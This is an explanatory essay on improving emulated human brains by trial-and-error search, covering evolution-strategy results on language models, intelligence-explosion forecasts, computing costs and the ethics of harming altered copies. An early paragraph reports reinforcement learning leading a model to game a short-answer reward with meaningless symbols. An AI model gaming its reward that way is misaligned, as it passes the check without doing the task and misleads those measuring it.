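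Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to train models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per round. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies on models with at most a few million weights. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised the average score on Countdown by 36.4 percentage points, while two forms of reinforcement learning raised it by 17.9 and 21.4 points with the same number of practice questions. One model with 3 billion weights went from 10.0% to 60.5% with evolution strategies and to 32.5% with the better form of reinforcement learning.

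Evolution strategies also seemed less prone to cheating. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a penalty for diverging from the original model. Evolution strategies didn't do this, even without the penalty. The researchers suggest that cheating usually works only with very precise weights, so most slightly altered copies of a cheating model would score badly.

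### Progress when every copy is worse

Evolution strategies can improve a model even when almost none of the altered copies is better than the current model. Partway through the 500 rounds of training by Dailey and colleagues, the share of copies that beat the current model fell to almost zero, but the model kept improving. The same thing happened in a small network that learned to read handwritten digits. A search that adopted a copy only if it beat the current model would have stopped improving at that point.

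This is possible because the noise is almost exactly the same size in every copy. Its size therefore lowers each copy's score by about the same amount, and the remaining differences in score depend mostly on the direction of the change. Dailey and colleagues shrank the changes and confirmed that those with relatively good scores at a large size still tended to do relatively well.

They also tried applying only the change from the best of the 30 copies in each round, shrunk to the size of a normal update. The model improved, but clearly less than when they averaged all 30. With much smaller changes, more copies beat the current model, but progress was slower overall because random variation in the scores hid the differences between copies.

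Using more than about 30 copies per round hardly improved the results. This number is unlikely to apply everywhere. Ba and colleagues found that a model with 0.5 billion weights got worse in later rounds with 8 or 16 copies per round but kept improving with 32 or 64. The number of copies mattered less for models three and six times larger.

Training a model from scratch may take far more copies. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained one with up to 1,048,576 copies per round. They made this practical by using a compact form of noise, which raised the training speed about a hundredfold for large models. Their language model predicted text slightly better than a standard model they trained in the usual way. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, later adapted the method to need one test per random direction instead of two. Their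 version did better in 11 of 14 comparisons with equal training time, and significantly worse in none.

An adult's brain has already learned a lot, so an emulation of one should be more like the trained models than the untrained ones. That is a reason to hope that dozens of variants per round might be enough, although nobody has tested this on a brain.

The number of rounds could be a bigger problem. With hour-long tests, 500 rounds take at least 500 subjective hours, or about three weeks. If each test is a six-month research project, the same 500 rounds take 250 subjective years. Evolution strategies make progress in many small steps, so they suit abilities that experimenters can measure quickly.

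The updates also change much more than they need to. Dailey and colleagues estimate that each one moved their model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the helpful one. Abdi and colleagues found that evolution strategies changed models far more than reinforcement learning did, and blamed this for the loss of earlier abilities. In an emulated person, the irrelevant changes would alter synapses that store memories and habits. Large language models can often withstand such changes, but that is weak evidence that a person's memories would survive 500 rounds.

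### Calculating which way to go

Evolution strategies estimate by trial and error which way to change the settings. If the experimenters can see inside the simulation, they may be able to calculate this instead. The result is a gradient, which lists how much a slight change to each setting would affect the score. They can then adjust every setting at once, each in the direction that improves the score.

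Backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial neural networks, finds a gradient much faster than changing each setting slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the simulation for each change. It runs the simulation once, then works backward from the error to calculate how much each setting contributed to it. This requires exact rules for how each part behaves, which any emulation would include, but it could work without a theory of how the parts produce thought.

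*Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that can do this for detailed models of neurons. One test network had 2,000 neurons and a million synapses. Simulating a fifth of a second of its activity took 21 seconds on one chip, and calculating the gradient for its 3.2 million settings took 144 seconds. Estimating the same gradient by changing one setting at a time would have taken more than two years.

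The team also compared gradients with genetic algorithms, which alter models and select among them without first calculating which changes would improve them. The task was to find settings that made a model neuron's voltage match a recording.

| Settings to find | Result |
|---|---|
| 19, simulated recording | Gradients needed almost ten times fewer simulations |
| 25, recordings from real cells | Similar quality when both methods had many parallel runs |
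| 1,390, simulated recording | The genetic algorithm's error was about 100 times as high, even with five times as many rounds |

Searching without gradients was therefore competitive when there were few settings to adjust, but much worse when there were many. In a larger demonstration, Deistler and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with 94.2% accuracy by adjusting about 106,000 settings. The settings stayed in roughly the same ranges as before training, but resetting some groups of them to their old values reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Much of what the network had learned was in the exact values of individual settings, which counts against searches that vary only a few brain-wide settings.

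Gradients would be much harder to use on a whole person. The longest recordings in these experiments lasted about a second, and Deistler and colleagues expect longer simulations to be difficult. Their memory task required working back through 20,000 time steps, while an hour-long test with steps of the same length would have 144 million. The method can also get stuck at a design that no small change improves, and it needs a score that varies smoothly, unlike one that only marks answers right or wrong.

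Experimenters might therefore use gradients for abilities that show within a second, such as holding a few digits in mind, and evolution strategies for anything that takes longer. Deistler and colleagues note that evolutionary methods sometimes match or beat backpropagation, and their simulator supports both. Training with gradients might also exploit a flaw in the test more quickly than evolution strategies would.

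### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

The most ambitious forecast is that emulations could set off an intelligence explosion by copying, changing and testing themselves. Once an improved emulation could design better changes than random ones, its successors would improve themselves faster and faster.

Results from language models make it more plausible than it seemed a few years ago that such a search would be efficient, although nobody has shown this for brains. Some emulations would probably try it. It is more doubtful that each round of improvement would speed up the next. An emulation that gained 3 IQ points in the first round would be hardly better at designing the second, and however clever it became, it couldn't finish a six-month test in a week. Early progress would therefore depend on blind search, and the gains might already be shrinking.

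In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) calls a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Emulation on its own is not clearly extendible, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Artificial evolution probably is extendible, since people can improve the algorithm and run it for longer. Chalmers also mentions that modifying emulated brains could make them more intelligent. The search described here would start with emulated brains and use artificial evolution to improve them.

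The argument could still fail if the human brain is a local maximum, meaning that there is no easy path from it to greater intelligence. Chalmers doesn't find this very plausible but doesn't rule it out. The limits that evolution faced, such as food supply and the width of the mother's pelvis, suggest that better brains are possible, but they don't show that a series of small changes to an adult brain can produce one.

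An explosion also requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. But Chalmers notes that returns may diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%.

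Progress could also speed up without much cleverer minds if there were more of them. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* describes emulated researchers who improve the software that runs them. Their stock of knowledge, s, grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

where h is the amount of hardware and e(s) is the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run at that level of knowledge. If e grows in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If e grows only with the square root of s, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If e grows faster than s, each doubling is quicker than the last, and there is an explosion. In this model, halving the hardware that an emulation needs doubles the number of researchers.

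Sotala cites a production-planning problem on which performance improved 43 million times between 1988 and 2003, with faster hardware accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. But people who understood the problem designed those algorithms. Sotala points out that a mind must understand its own design to know which changes make sense, and that uploads may find this harder. The example therefore suggests what might happen after an emulation learned how brains work, but it is a poor guide to what blind search could achieve before then.

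### Forecasts of modest change

Hanson expects much less. In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he predicts an initial burst of exploration, after which the range of workable tweaks would grow slowly and perhaps not add much value. His prediction depends on three conditions: brains remain hard to understand, people find the best tweaks early, and later tweaks are worth little. The shrinking gains in the language model experiments are consistent with his prediction. The averaging results are evidence against it, since those models kept improving long after random changes had stopped producing better copies.

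Hanson also doubts that extra intelligence would change emulation society much, and he could be right even if the gains were fairly large. Emulations would already be copies of some of the most able people alive, and they would still compete for work and rent hardware if they were all 10 IQ points smarter.

The distribution of work might change more, if Shulman is right that slightly more productive groups could outbid the rest. *Variations* also predicts that tweaks will help a few top groups take a larger share of the economy, but slowly. The disagreement is partly about how easily competitors could copy an improvement. A general discovery, such as a better setting for dopamine, would probably spread, but a change that worked only in copies of one person would give those copies a lasting lead.

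### Whether artificial intelligence would come first

Some people doubt that anyone would ever need this search. They argue that anyone who could alter emulated brains to think better would probably understand intelligence well enough to build an artificial mind from scratch.

The reply is that neither emulation nor any of these searches requires a theory of thinking.

Artificial intelligence could easily come first for other reasons, though. Researchers would have to scan and simulate many smaller brains before a human one, and what they learned could help improve artificial networks years before the first human emulation. Evolution strategies already work on language models, which are much quicker to test than people.

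If artificial minds were already cleverer than people, the search would matter much less as a route to greater intelligence. Emulations might still be worth improving because they start with human values, but that advantage would last only if the search preserved those values.

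## What the search would cost in computing

Making a variant takes little computing, because it only means copying a file and changing some numbers. Most of the computing goes into testing, because a computer has to run a whole emulated brain for as long as the test lasts. At today's prices, one round of 1,000 variants with 100 one-hour sessions each would cost an estimated $1 billion to $4 billion. The estimate is rough because nobody has run such an emulation.

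### From synapses to dollars

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs per second. Zanichelli and colleagues worked out how many FLOP/s emulating a human brain would take at different levels of detail. The more realistic of their two main examples divides each neuron into five electrical compartments, includes synapses that weaken with use and then recover, and updates every part 10,000 times per simulated second.

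| Part of the model | Number | FLOP/s for each | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 3.45 million | 3 × 10^17 |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 80,000 | 1.4 × 10^19 |

Simulating synapses accounts for 98% of the computation. An H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI, performs about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s on this kind of calculation, so the arithmetic alone would need 209,000 of them. The chips also have to fetch the state of every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Allowing for this, the 2026 memo on emulation estimates that the task would need hardware equivalent to 400,000 to a million H100s.

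Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so at least 99.9% of the synapse updates are wasted because no signal has arrived. A more efficient program would update each synapse only when a signal arrived, calculating in one step how the synapse had changed since the last signal. Each update would take about 100 operations, so a synapse receiving one signal a second would need about 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000.

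The neurons still need 10,000 updates a second, so the total falls only to about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a 44th of the original. Chips also handle scattered signals inefficiently, and the rules for long-term learning, which the original figure leaves out, add more computation. Less precise arithmetic offsets some of this. The memo's final range is about 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

Memory then becomes the limit. The strengths, connections and recent history of all the synapses take up 3 to 5 petabytes, and one H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Storing 3.5 petabytes takes about 40,000 chips, even if their processors are idle much of the time. The memo assumes that removing the weakest synapses would reduce this to about 20,000 chips, or 10,000 on optimistic assumptions. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, so 20,000 cost about $40,000 an hour.

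The central figure therefore relies on deleting roughly two-fifths of a person's synapses to get from 3.5 petabytes to 2, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model. That is a large change to a brain meant to serve as the unaltered baseline. Keeping every synapse would cost about $80,000 an hour.

Running the emulation faster would make each subjective hour cheaper. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory. When memory determines the number of chips, the extra speed is almost free. Each of the 20,000 chips needs about 11 microseconds to update its share of the neurons. It has 100 microseconds to do so at human speed and 20 at five times human speed, but would have only 10 at ten times, which is too few. So the memo puts the maximum at about five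 times human speed, which brings the cost down to $8,000 per subjective hour.

No simulation has come near that speed. The largest one the memo mentions, from 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of real time. Zanichelli and colleagues think the main hardware obstacles for mammal brains are memory and the connections between chips, ahead of processing power. Faster processors might therefore not help much.

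### Why matching the brain's abilities could take far less

Carlsmith (2020) concluded in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. The memo's range for an emulation is 300 to 1,000 times higher.

Much of the gap comes from what each estimate counts. The most common method that Carlsmith reviews counts the signals arriving at synapses. If 170 trillion synapses each receive one signal a second, and each signal takes six operations, the total is about 10^15 FLOP/s. An emulation also has to track the voltage in every compartment of every neuron, which takes up most of its computation when it doesn't update idle synapses.

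The two estimates also differ in purpose. Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to turn the same inputs into equally good outputs by any method, and set aside whether the result would be the same person. An emulation has to preserve someone's memories and habits even when a task doesn't require them. Carlsmith also assumed that computer memory would be plentiful, but an emulation is so demanding because of the memory it needs. The lower figure is therefore a poor guide to the computing resources an emulation would need, but it suggests that some other system could do the same work with far fewer.

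An emulation could also need far more computing power than the memo assumes. Carlsmith cites estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom that run from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole groups of neurons, to 10^43, for one that follows the random behavior of single molecules. Most people they polled at a workshop on emulation expected the requirement to fall between 10^18 and 10^25, though Carlsmith warns that the attendees were probably not a representative group. At 10^25 FLOP/s, without any savings, one emulation would need about 150 billion H100s.

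Extra chemical detail matters for this search because experimenters can adjust only what the model contains. Tracking the average level of dopamine in each region would add almost nothing to the cost. Tracking it separately at every synapse would add at least one number per synapse. Even at two bytes each, those numbers would fill about 4,250 more chips and add $8,500 an hour.

### The bill for one round

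Testing the 1,000 variants takes 100,000 subjective hours in total. At $40,000 per hour of computing, this costs $4 billion at human speed or $0.8 billion at five times human speed. Testing the baseline 10,000 times adds another tenth. The memo's estimate for scanning a human brain with the best available combination of methods is also about $4 billion, so a round could cost as much as the scan. Under the assumptions used earlier, spending $0.8 billion on the search would buy a gain of about 3 IQ points. The same money would employ 2,000 senior professionals for a year at $200 an hour.

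Running all 1,000 variants at once would take 20 million H100-equivalents, half the memo's estimate of the world's AI hardware at the end of 2026. Anyone who tried to rent that much would push the price well above $2 an hour. With 1% of the world's hardware, the experimenters could run 20 emulations at a time and finish a round in about six weeks at five times human speed. Running all 100,000 sessions at once would take 50 times as much AI hardware as exists. For now, that shortage rules out the fastest and most worrying version of the search, in which a round takes little more than an hour.

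Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Cost of one round |
|---|---|
| 20,000 chips, human speed, 100 one-hour sessions | $4 billion |
| 10,000 or 40,000 chips per emulation | $2 billion or $8 billion |
| Five times human speed | $0.8 billion |
| 1/120 of human speed | $480 billion |
| 25 or 400 sessions per variant | $1 billion or $16 billion |
| Every synapse updated 10,000 times a second | $80 billion to $200 billion |
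| One six-month project per variant instead of the sessions | $175 billion |
| One year-long test per variant instead of the sessions | $350 billion |

The length of the test affects the cost more than anything else experimenters can choose. Even with only 30 finalists, a year-long trial would cost $10.5 billion at human speed, or $2.1 billion at five times human speed, which is more than the round that selected them cost. This is a serious problem for safety, because an operator trying to save money would cut the long trials first, and those are the ones that could reveal slow damage to learning or personality.

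If the effects of the changes were half as large as assumed, the experimenters would need four times as many sessions to measure them equally well.

These figures use present prices, although human emulation is probably decades away. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) reported that ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper in twenty years, and a $0.8 billion round would cost $0.8 million. Memory would have to become cheaper just as quickly, and it might not. Still, today's prices are weak evidence that the search would be unaffordable by the time anyone could attempt it.

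### Storing the copies

Storage could cost as much as testing if the experimenters kept a full saved state for each of the 1,000 variants. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing one 4-petabyte state costs $80,000 a month, so storing all 1,000 would cost nearly $1 billion a year.

A variant doesn't need to be stored as a full state, because it begins as the baseline plus a change. If the change affects a few brain-wide settings, a few numbers describe it. Even random noise in every synapse takes almost no space to store if a random number generator produced it, because the same starting number will produce the same noise again.

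The copies' experiences are harder to compress. If every session starts from a saved state, the round ends with 100,000 slightly different minds, each with its own memory of one hour. Storing them all in full would cost $8 billion a month. If an hour changed only 1% of the stored data, storing just the differences would cost $80 million a month.

The experimenters could instead record each session's inputs and random numbers, then rerun the session if they wanted that copy back. This works only if the simulation gives exactly the same result every time. On a large machine that takes some care, because chips that add the same signals in a different order can round the sum differently. Each rerun would also take as much computing as the original session. Without some such method, though, keeping a promise to store rejected copies would be very expensive.

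### Testing less, or testing something smaller

The simplest way to cut the cost is to stop testing weak variants early. The two-stage screening described earlier takes 28,000 hours, or $224 million at five times human speed. If 900 variants could not function and the experimenters took ten minutes to notice each failure, testing them would take only 150 hours, or $1.2 million. Fragile brains would therefore make a round cheaper but leave fewer variants to choose from.

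A search that learns from every variant might be cheaper still. The language models that improved over 500 rounds used only 30 copies per round. If 30 copies per round were also enough for a brain, and each copy needed only a single one-hour session, 500 rounds would total 15,000 hours and cost $120 million at five times human speed. That is less than a sixth of the cost of one round in the main example. This may well not work, because a brain might need more copies, and one session might be too noisy.

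Calculating gradients would need fewer runs, but to work backward through a simulation, the computer must store earlier states or compute them again. Storing them is hard for a whole brain because memory is the scarcest resource.

Experimenters could also test only part of a brain. A region with 1% of the synapses would fit on about 200 chips, so a round of the same length would cost $40 million at human speed. They would record the signals that entered the region in the baseline and play them into each altered version. This would quickly expose a change that made the region fire out of control. It would be much less useful for finding improvements, because nobody knows what most regions should do differently to make a person cleverer. The recorded signals also couldn't react to what the region did, as the rest of a living brain would.

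Most synapses start out the same in variants of one scan, so a computer could save some memory by storing the common part once and keeping a separate list of differences for each variant. At human speed, one emulation uses only about a quarter of the processing power of its 20,000 chips, so perhaps four variants could run on them together. But running one emulation at five times human speed already uses that spare power, leaving none for other variants.

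Practicing on emulations of smaller animals would cost far less. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one chip can simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system. A mouse brain is about 1/2,400 the volume of a human brain. If the hardware shrinks in proportion, a mouse emulation would need eight or nine chips and cost about $17 an hour. A round of 100,000 hours would cost about $1.7 million, and the 20 rounds of maze-solving suggested earlier would cost about $33 million. Experimenters could run these rounds before deciding whether to spend billions on the human version.

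### Training a cheaper network to imitate the emulation

Another option is distillation, which means training an artificial network to imitate the emulation. An H100 does arithmetic about 15 times as fast for artificial networks as for a simulated brain, so a single H100 could do the arithmetic for about $2 an hour if the network needed only Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. According to the memo, distillation is plausible for the next few seconds of someone's behavior, but much less certain for months or years, in which memories and beliefs change. To learn those changes, the network might need examples from emulations that had lived through them, which would cost $350 million per subjective year at human speed.

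A distilled network that imitates the baseline also doesn't show how the baseline would behave with more dopamine. The experimenters would have to train a new imitation for every variant, or run enough variants to teach one network how different changes affect behavior. They could use a network that predicted those effects even roughly to choose which variants to test in full. But a network that reproduced only the person's behavior would be a simulation, and nobody could test changes to the brain by altering it.

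### Searching for a cheaper emulation

The same search could aim to make an emulation run on less computing power instead of making it smarter. Hanson expected large reductions to be easy at first but soon run out.

Critics doubted that anyone could make an emulation run on a thousandth of the computing power without understanding it. They argued that a method powerful enough to do this without driving the emulation insane could also upgrade it. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed, so developers could save a great deal of computing by leaving some out.

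The memo's figures partly support Hanson. Skipping calculations for idle synapses and using less precise arithmetic reduces the requirement from 400,000 or more chips to about 40,000, and neither step depends on a theory of thinking. But the $40,000 price already includes those savings. Further savings would have to come from simplifying the brain itself, which puts the person's abilities at greater risk. Even if the synapses required no computing, the neurons would need about 2,300 chips to run at human speed, unless the developers simplified them too.

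Hanson later suggested discarding parts of the brain that a job doesn't use. He thinks evolution may have made brains adaptable by giving them a large collection of mental tools that can be combined in many ways to do most tasks. If so, developers might be able to remove 50% to 90% of an emulation's modules before its work suffered too much.

Removing 90% would reduce the cost from $40,000 an hour to $4,000, or $800 per subjective hour at five times human speed. That is still four times what a senior professional costs. It is also unclear which parts an employer could safely remove. The cerebellum, for example, helps to coordinate speech. It has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons but a much smaller share of its synapses, so removing it would save a lot of arithmetic but little memory. If Hanson is right about why brains have spare tools, an emulation without them would also cope less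 well when its job changed.

Looking for hardware savings could still be a better investment than looking for intelligence, at least at first. One emulation running all year at human speed costs $350 million. If a round costing $0.8 billion cut the hardware each emulation needs by 10%, an owner running 23 emulations would recover the money in a year. Every later round of testing would also be 10% cheaper.

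These savings could eventually make further savings easier to find. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* argues that once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, a project can replace its staff with copies, and only hardware limits how many work on further savings. In its scenario, a government gives the project a large share of the nation's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies. But at the memo's prices, an emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much as a human professional per hour of work, and all the AI hardware in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations, so human engineers or artificial intelligence would have to find most of the early savings.

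### What evolution spent

A billion-dollar round is tiny compared with the search that produced the human brain. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat that search. They put the number of neurons in all the world's animals at about 10^25 and assumed that a computer would have to simulate that many through a billion years of evolution. To finish in one year, it would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron was.

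Even the lowest figure comes to about 3 × 10^38 operations over the year. The 100,000 hours of testing in the running example take about 2 × 10^26 operations, so evolution's search was equivalent to more than a trillion such rounds.

Other estimates are also enormous. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt start from researcher Ajeya Cotra's figure of 10^41 operations and propose an upper limit of about 2 × 10^40. They base this limit on how much energy the Earth has received from the sun and how efficiently a human body turns energy into computation. They also list criticisms of Cotra's figure, including that it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. One critic estimates that simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10^60 operations.

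Engineers could skip much of what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution rarely selected for intelligence alone. It kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and much of the selection came from contests between immune systems and parasites. They say avoiding such waste could reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. They also note that testing candidates usually takes more computing than any other part of an evolutionary search, which is clearly true of emulations.

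Experimenters would save far more computing by starting with an emulation of a finished human brain, because they wouldn't have to evolve neurons, vision or language. But the next improvement could still take a lot of computing. Fewer than 10 million people were alive at any time before farming, and our species is about 300,000 years old, so its early history may have included as much as 3 trillion years of human experience. A round of the search includes about 11 years. The experimenters would have to get far more improvement from each year of experience than natural selection did. They might well do this by testing for the ability they wanted and comparing copies that differ in known ways.

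### Buying the same work from artificial intelligence

The memo concludes that emulations would probably never compete with purpose-built AI for intellectual work. The 20,000 H100s that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. If later models needed 100 chips each, the same hardware would still run 200. An AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person might take several hours at $40,000 an hour, which makes the emulation about a million times as expensive.

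These comparisons are not quite fair, according to the memo itself, because paying for a few pages of text is not the same as paying for a person's judgment. But the brain evolved under tight physical limits, and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. An emulation has to reproduce all of that, while the designers of an AI system can leave it out. According to the memo, an emulation could be worth its price only for work that requires a particular person, or at least a human being.

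## What the search does to the copies

An emulation reproduces a whole person, which makes it expensive to run and means that an experiment on one might wrong somebody. Whether it does depends on moral status, which *The Interests of Digital Minds* explains by comparing a pyramid with a dog. What happens to a pyramid matters only because it matters to people. Kicking a dog for no good reason is wrong even with the owner's permission, because it harms the dog. If variants have moral status, owning the scan and the hardware doesn't entitle an employer to do whatever it likes to them.

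Philosophers disagree about what gives something moral status. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that only psychological and social properties bear on it directly, so being made of silicon makes no difference in itself. Many people would also require conscious experience, since without it there is nobody to harm. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some philosophers deny this and the debate is far from settled. An emulated person would behave as if it had plans, friendships and a strong wish not to be damaged, so on some accounts it would have a claim to protection even if it felt nothing.

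### Whether an emulation would feel anything

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They think consciousness depends on the structure of the computation, not the material that carries it out. Chalmers defends a similar view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Throughout, the patient behaves as before and describes the taste of coffee in the same way. It would be odd if the experience had faded and the patient could not notice.

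The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer simulating a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculator gives real answers, so the objection settles little until we know whether feeling is more like rain or more like arithmetic. Some scientific theories support Searle's objection. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system act on one another, so an emulation on ordinary chips might feel almost nothing while behaving exactly like a person. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it lets a system have any amount of consciousness regardless of its psychology. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, is less confident than they are, and thinks consciousness might depend on what a system is made of as well as how it is organized.

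Sandberg has suggested that researchers may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it feels conscious or is in pain. But a faithful emulation would answer as its original would have, whether or not it felt anything. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival, quotes a respondent who made a similar point about survival. An emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would stay enthusiastic, the respondent said, because otherwise it wouldn't be faithful.

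### Assuming the most

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, suggests that researchers who don't know the answer should assume that an emulation could have every mental property of the original and treat it accordingly, as BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* reports. Researchers would then have the same duties to an emulated mouse as to a real one. Sandberg explained in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that this might mean giving it virtual painkillers or leaving pain out of the model. Sandberg first worried about this when switching off an office computer one evening deleted a neural network. The network was simpler than bacteria, but a complex enough one might be worth caring about.

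The rule could hinder a lot of harmless research. In *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, Sandberg worries about CyberChild, a model with just 21 neurons in each of its brain regions. His concern is that the regions form a fairly complex network, in some ways closer to a whole organism than much larger models are. If a model that small is a concern, so are many others in neuroscience, most of which probably feel nothing. In practice the rule is less restrictive, because the care it requires depends on the original. Researchers may do nearly anything to a living fly, so the rule would let them do the same to an emulated one.

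For emulated people the rule is much stricter. No ethics committee would let researchers alter a healthy volunteer's brain at random, so the rule would forbid most of what happens in a round. It would also make it hard to stop an experiment that had gone wrong. Sandberg notes that if doctors may not turn off a human patient's life support, researchers may not shut down an emulation in the same condition, and they could be left with many emulated patients and no prospect of curing them. At $350 million a year each, 50 such patients would cost $17.5 billion a year.

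If emulations feel nothing, that money and the lost research would be wasted. If the chance that they feel is one in ten, counting a tenth of the harm may be a fair way to make one decision. But the risk doesn't average out over many copies, because either nearly all of them can suffer or none can. Running more rounds therefore increases the possible harm without changing the chance that it is real.

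Caution also does less harm here than in medicine, because few people are likely to die for lack of a slightly cleverer emulation, and artificial intelligence could probably do the same work for far less money. Sandberg's other warning, that "it is just a simulation" is a convenient belief, applies to any laboratory. The belief saves work and avoids arguments, and people who have decided that something doesn't matter are reluctant to reopen the question.

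### Harm inside a computer

Mistreatment of emulations would be easier to hide than mistreatment of human volunteers. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison, mistreat and kill digital minds inside one privately owned computer without anyone outside noticing. They suggest that society may need something like child protection services for digital minds. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, likewise treats the helplessness of conscious emulations as largely a problem of designing the right institutions.

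Bostrom's term "mind crime" covers cases in which an artificial intelligence creates conscious beings within its own thinking and harms them. It might do so without intending cruelty, because predicting a person's reactions in enough detail may amount to running a person. This complicates the idea of saving money by training a network to predict how each change would affect behavior. A crude predictor would probably be harmless, but a network that could reproduce, minute by minute, what a terrified variant would do might contain something that feels terror.

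*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) comes closest to describing this search among recent work on digital suffering. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that builds an emulation named Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and adjusting the result by trial and error. Emma spends about a million subjective years in states resembling dreaming or psychosis before she can think coherently. The company then tests and alters her, and later her copies, for about ten billion more. Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company probably wrongs her, including destroying earlier versions and causing suffering. They say the story isn't meant as a forecast of how a typical emulation will fare.

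A search that starts with one working adult would avoid Emma's worst million years, but an argument by Bradley and Saad still applies to it. They doubt that the company could cancel the wrong it did to Emma by giving her a great deal of pleasure. Pleasure given to someone else certainly couldn't cancel it, just as a thief can't make amends by giving a present to a stranger. In a round of 1,000 variants, 999 would bear most of the harm, so the future that the remaining one gets could not make up for it.

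### Eleven years with an altered brain

The running example gives a rough idea of the amount of harm. The figures below use the same guesses as the calculation of gains (an average effect of −0.5 standard deviations and a spread of 0.3) and assume 100 hours per variant.

| Ability compared with the baseline | Variants | Subjective time in the round |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 48 | 7 months |
| Worse by up to 0.5 | 452 | 5.2 years |
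| Worse by 0.5 to 1 | 452 | 5.2 years |
| Worse by more than 1 | 48 | 7 months |

About 95% of the variants are therefore less able than the person they came from, and together they live about 95,000 of the round's 100,000 hours, or nearly 11 years. Ten rounds would include more than a century of impaired life. If each test were a six-month project, a single round would include about 475 years of impaired life.

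The experimenters could reduce these figures a good deal. The two-stage screening described earlier would cut the impaired time to roughly 23,000 hours, and nearly all the worst-affected variants would stop after ten sessions. Halving the size of the changes would help even more. Under the model used earlier, it would cut the average loss to about 0.125 standard deviations and slightly raise the expected gain, to about 0.22. Under these assumptions, the experimenters would have no reason to make the larger changes.

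Evolution strategies look worse from this point of view, because nearly every copy in the later rounds would be impaired. But if 30 one-hour copies per round were enough, the copies in all 500 rounds would together have less than a sixth as much experience as those in the main example.

### Which impairments would hurt

A copy can score lower without suffering. The assumed average loss of 0.5 standard deviations is about how much a person's score in a single session typically differs from their own average. Someone who has slept badly may lose that much and hardly mind. Recalling things more slowly or holding fewer digits in mind would mostly just lower a copy's score.

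Panic, severe depression and threatening hallucinations would be suffering by any standard. So would some effects that sound minor, such as akathisia, an inner restlessness that some patients describe as unbearable. Drugs that block dopamine can cause it, and dopamine is among the first settings experimenters would want to adjust. But a full-blown seizure may be less bad than it looks, because people usually lose consciousness during one.

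Confusion is harder to classify. A variant remembers being the baseline a moment ago, so it may notice that it can no longer find words or follow a familiar proof. Bradley and Saad count this kind of distress among the harms to Emma. Another variant with the same loss might be cheerful and unaware of it. Some changes, such as removing a copy's affection for its children, would harm the copy even if it felt fine.

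Shulman expected most alterations to leave copies impaired or mentally ill. The table covers ability rather than distress, so it doesn't measure the second group. Suppose 5% of the variants, or 50 of them, were in severe distress. If they all completed their 100 sessions, the round would include 5,000 hours of severe distress, nearly seven months. If the experimenters permanently stopped each one within ten subjective minutes, the total would be about eight hours. At five times human speed, ten subjective minutes pass in two minutes of laboratory time, so the experimenters would have to act quickly.

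If the experimenters restart every session from a saved state, no copy endures more than an hour, and dread and exhaustion can't build up. But a copy also can't get used to its condition, or know that it has been through earlier sessions and that they ended.

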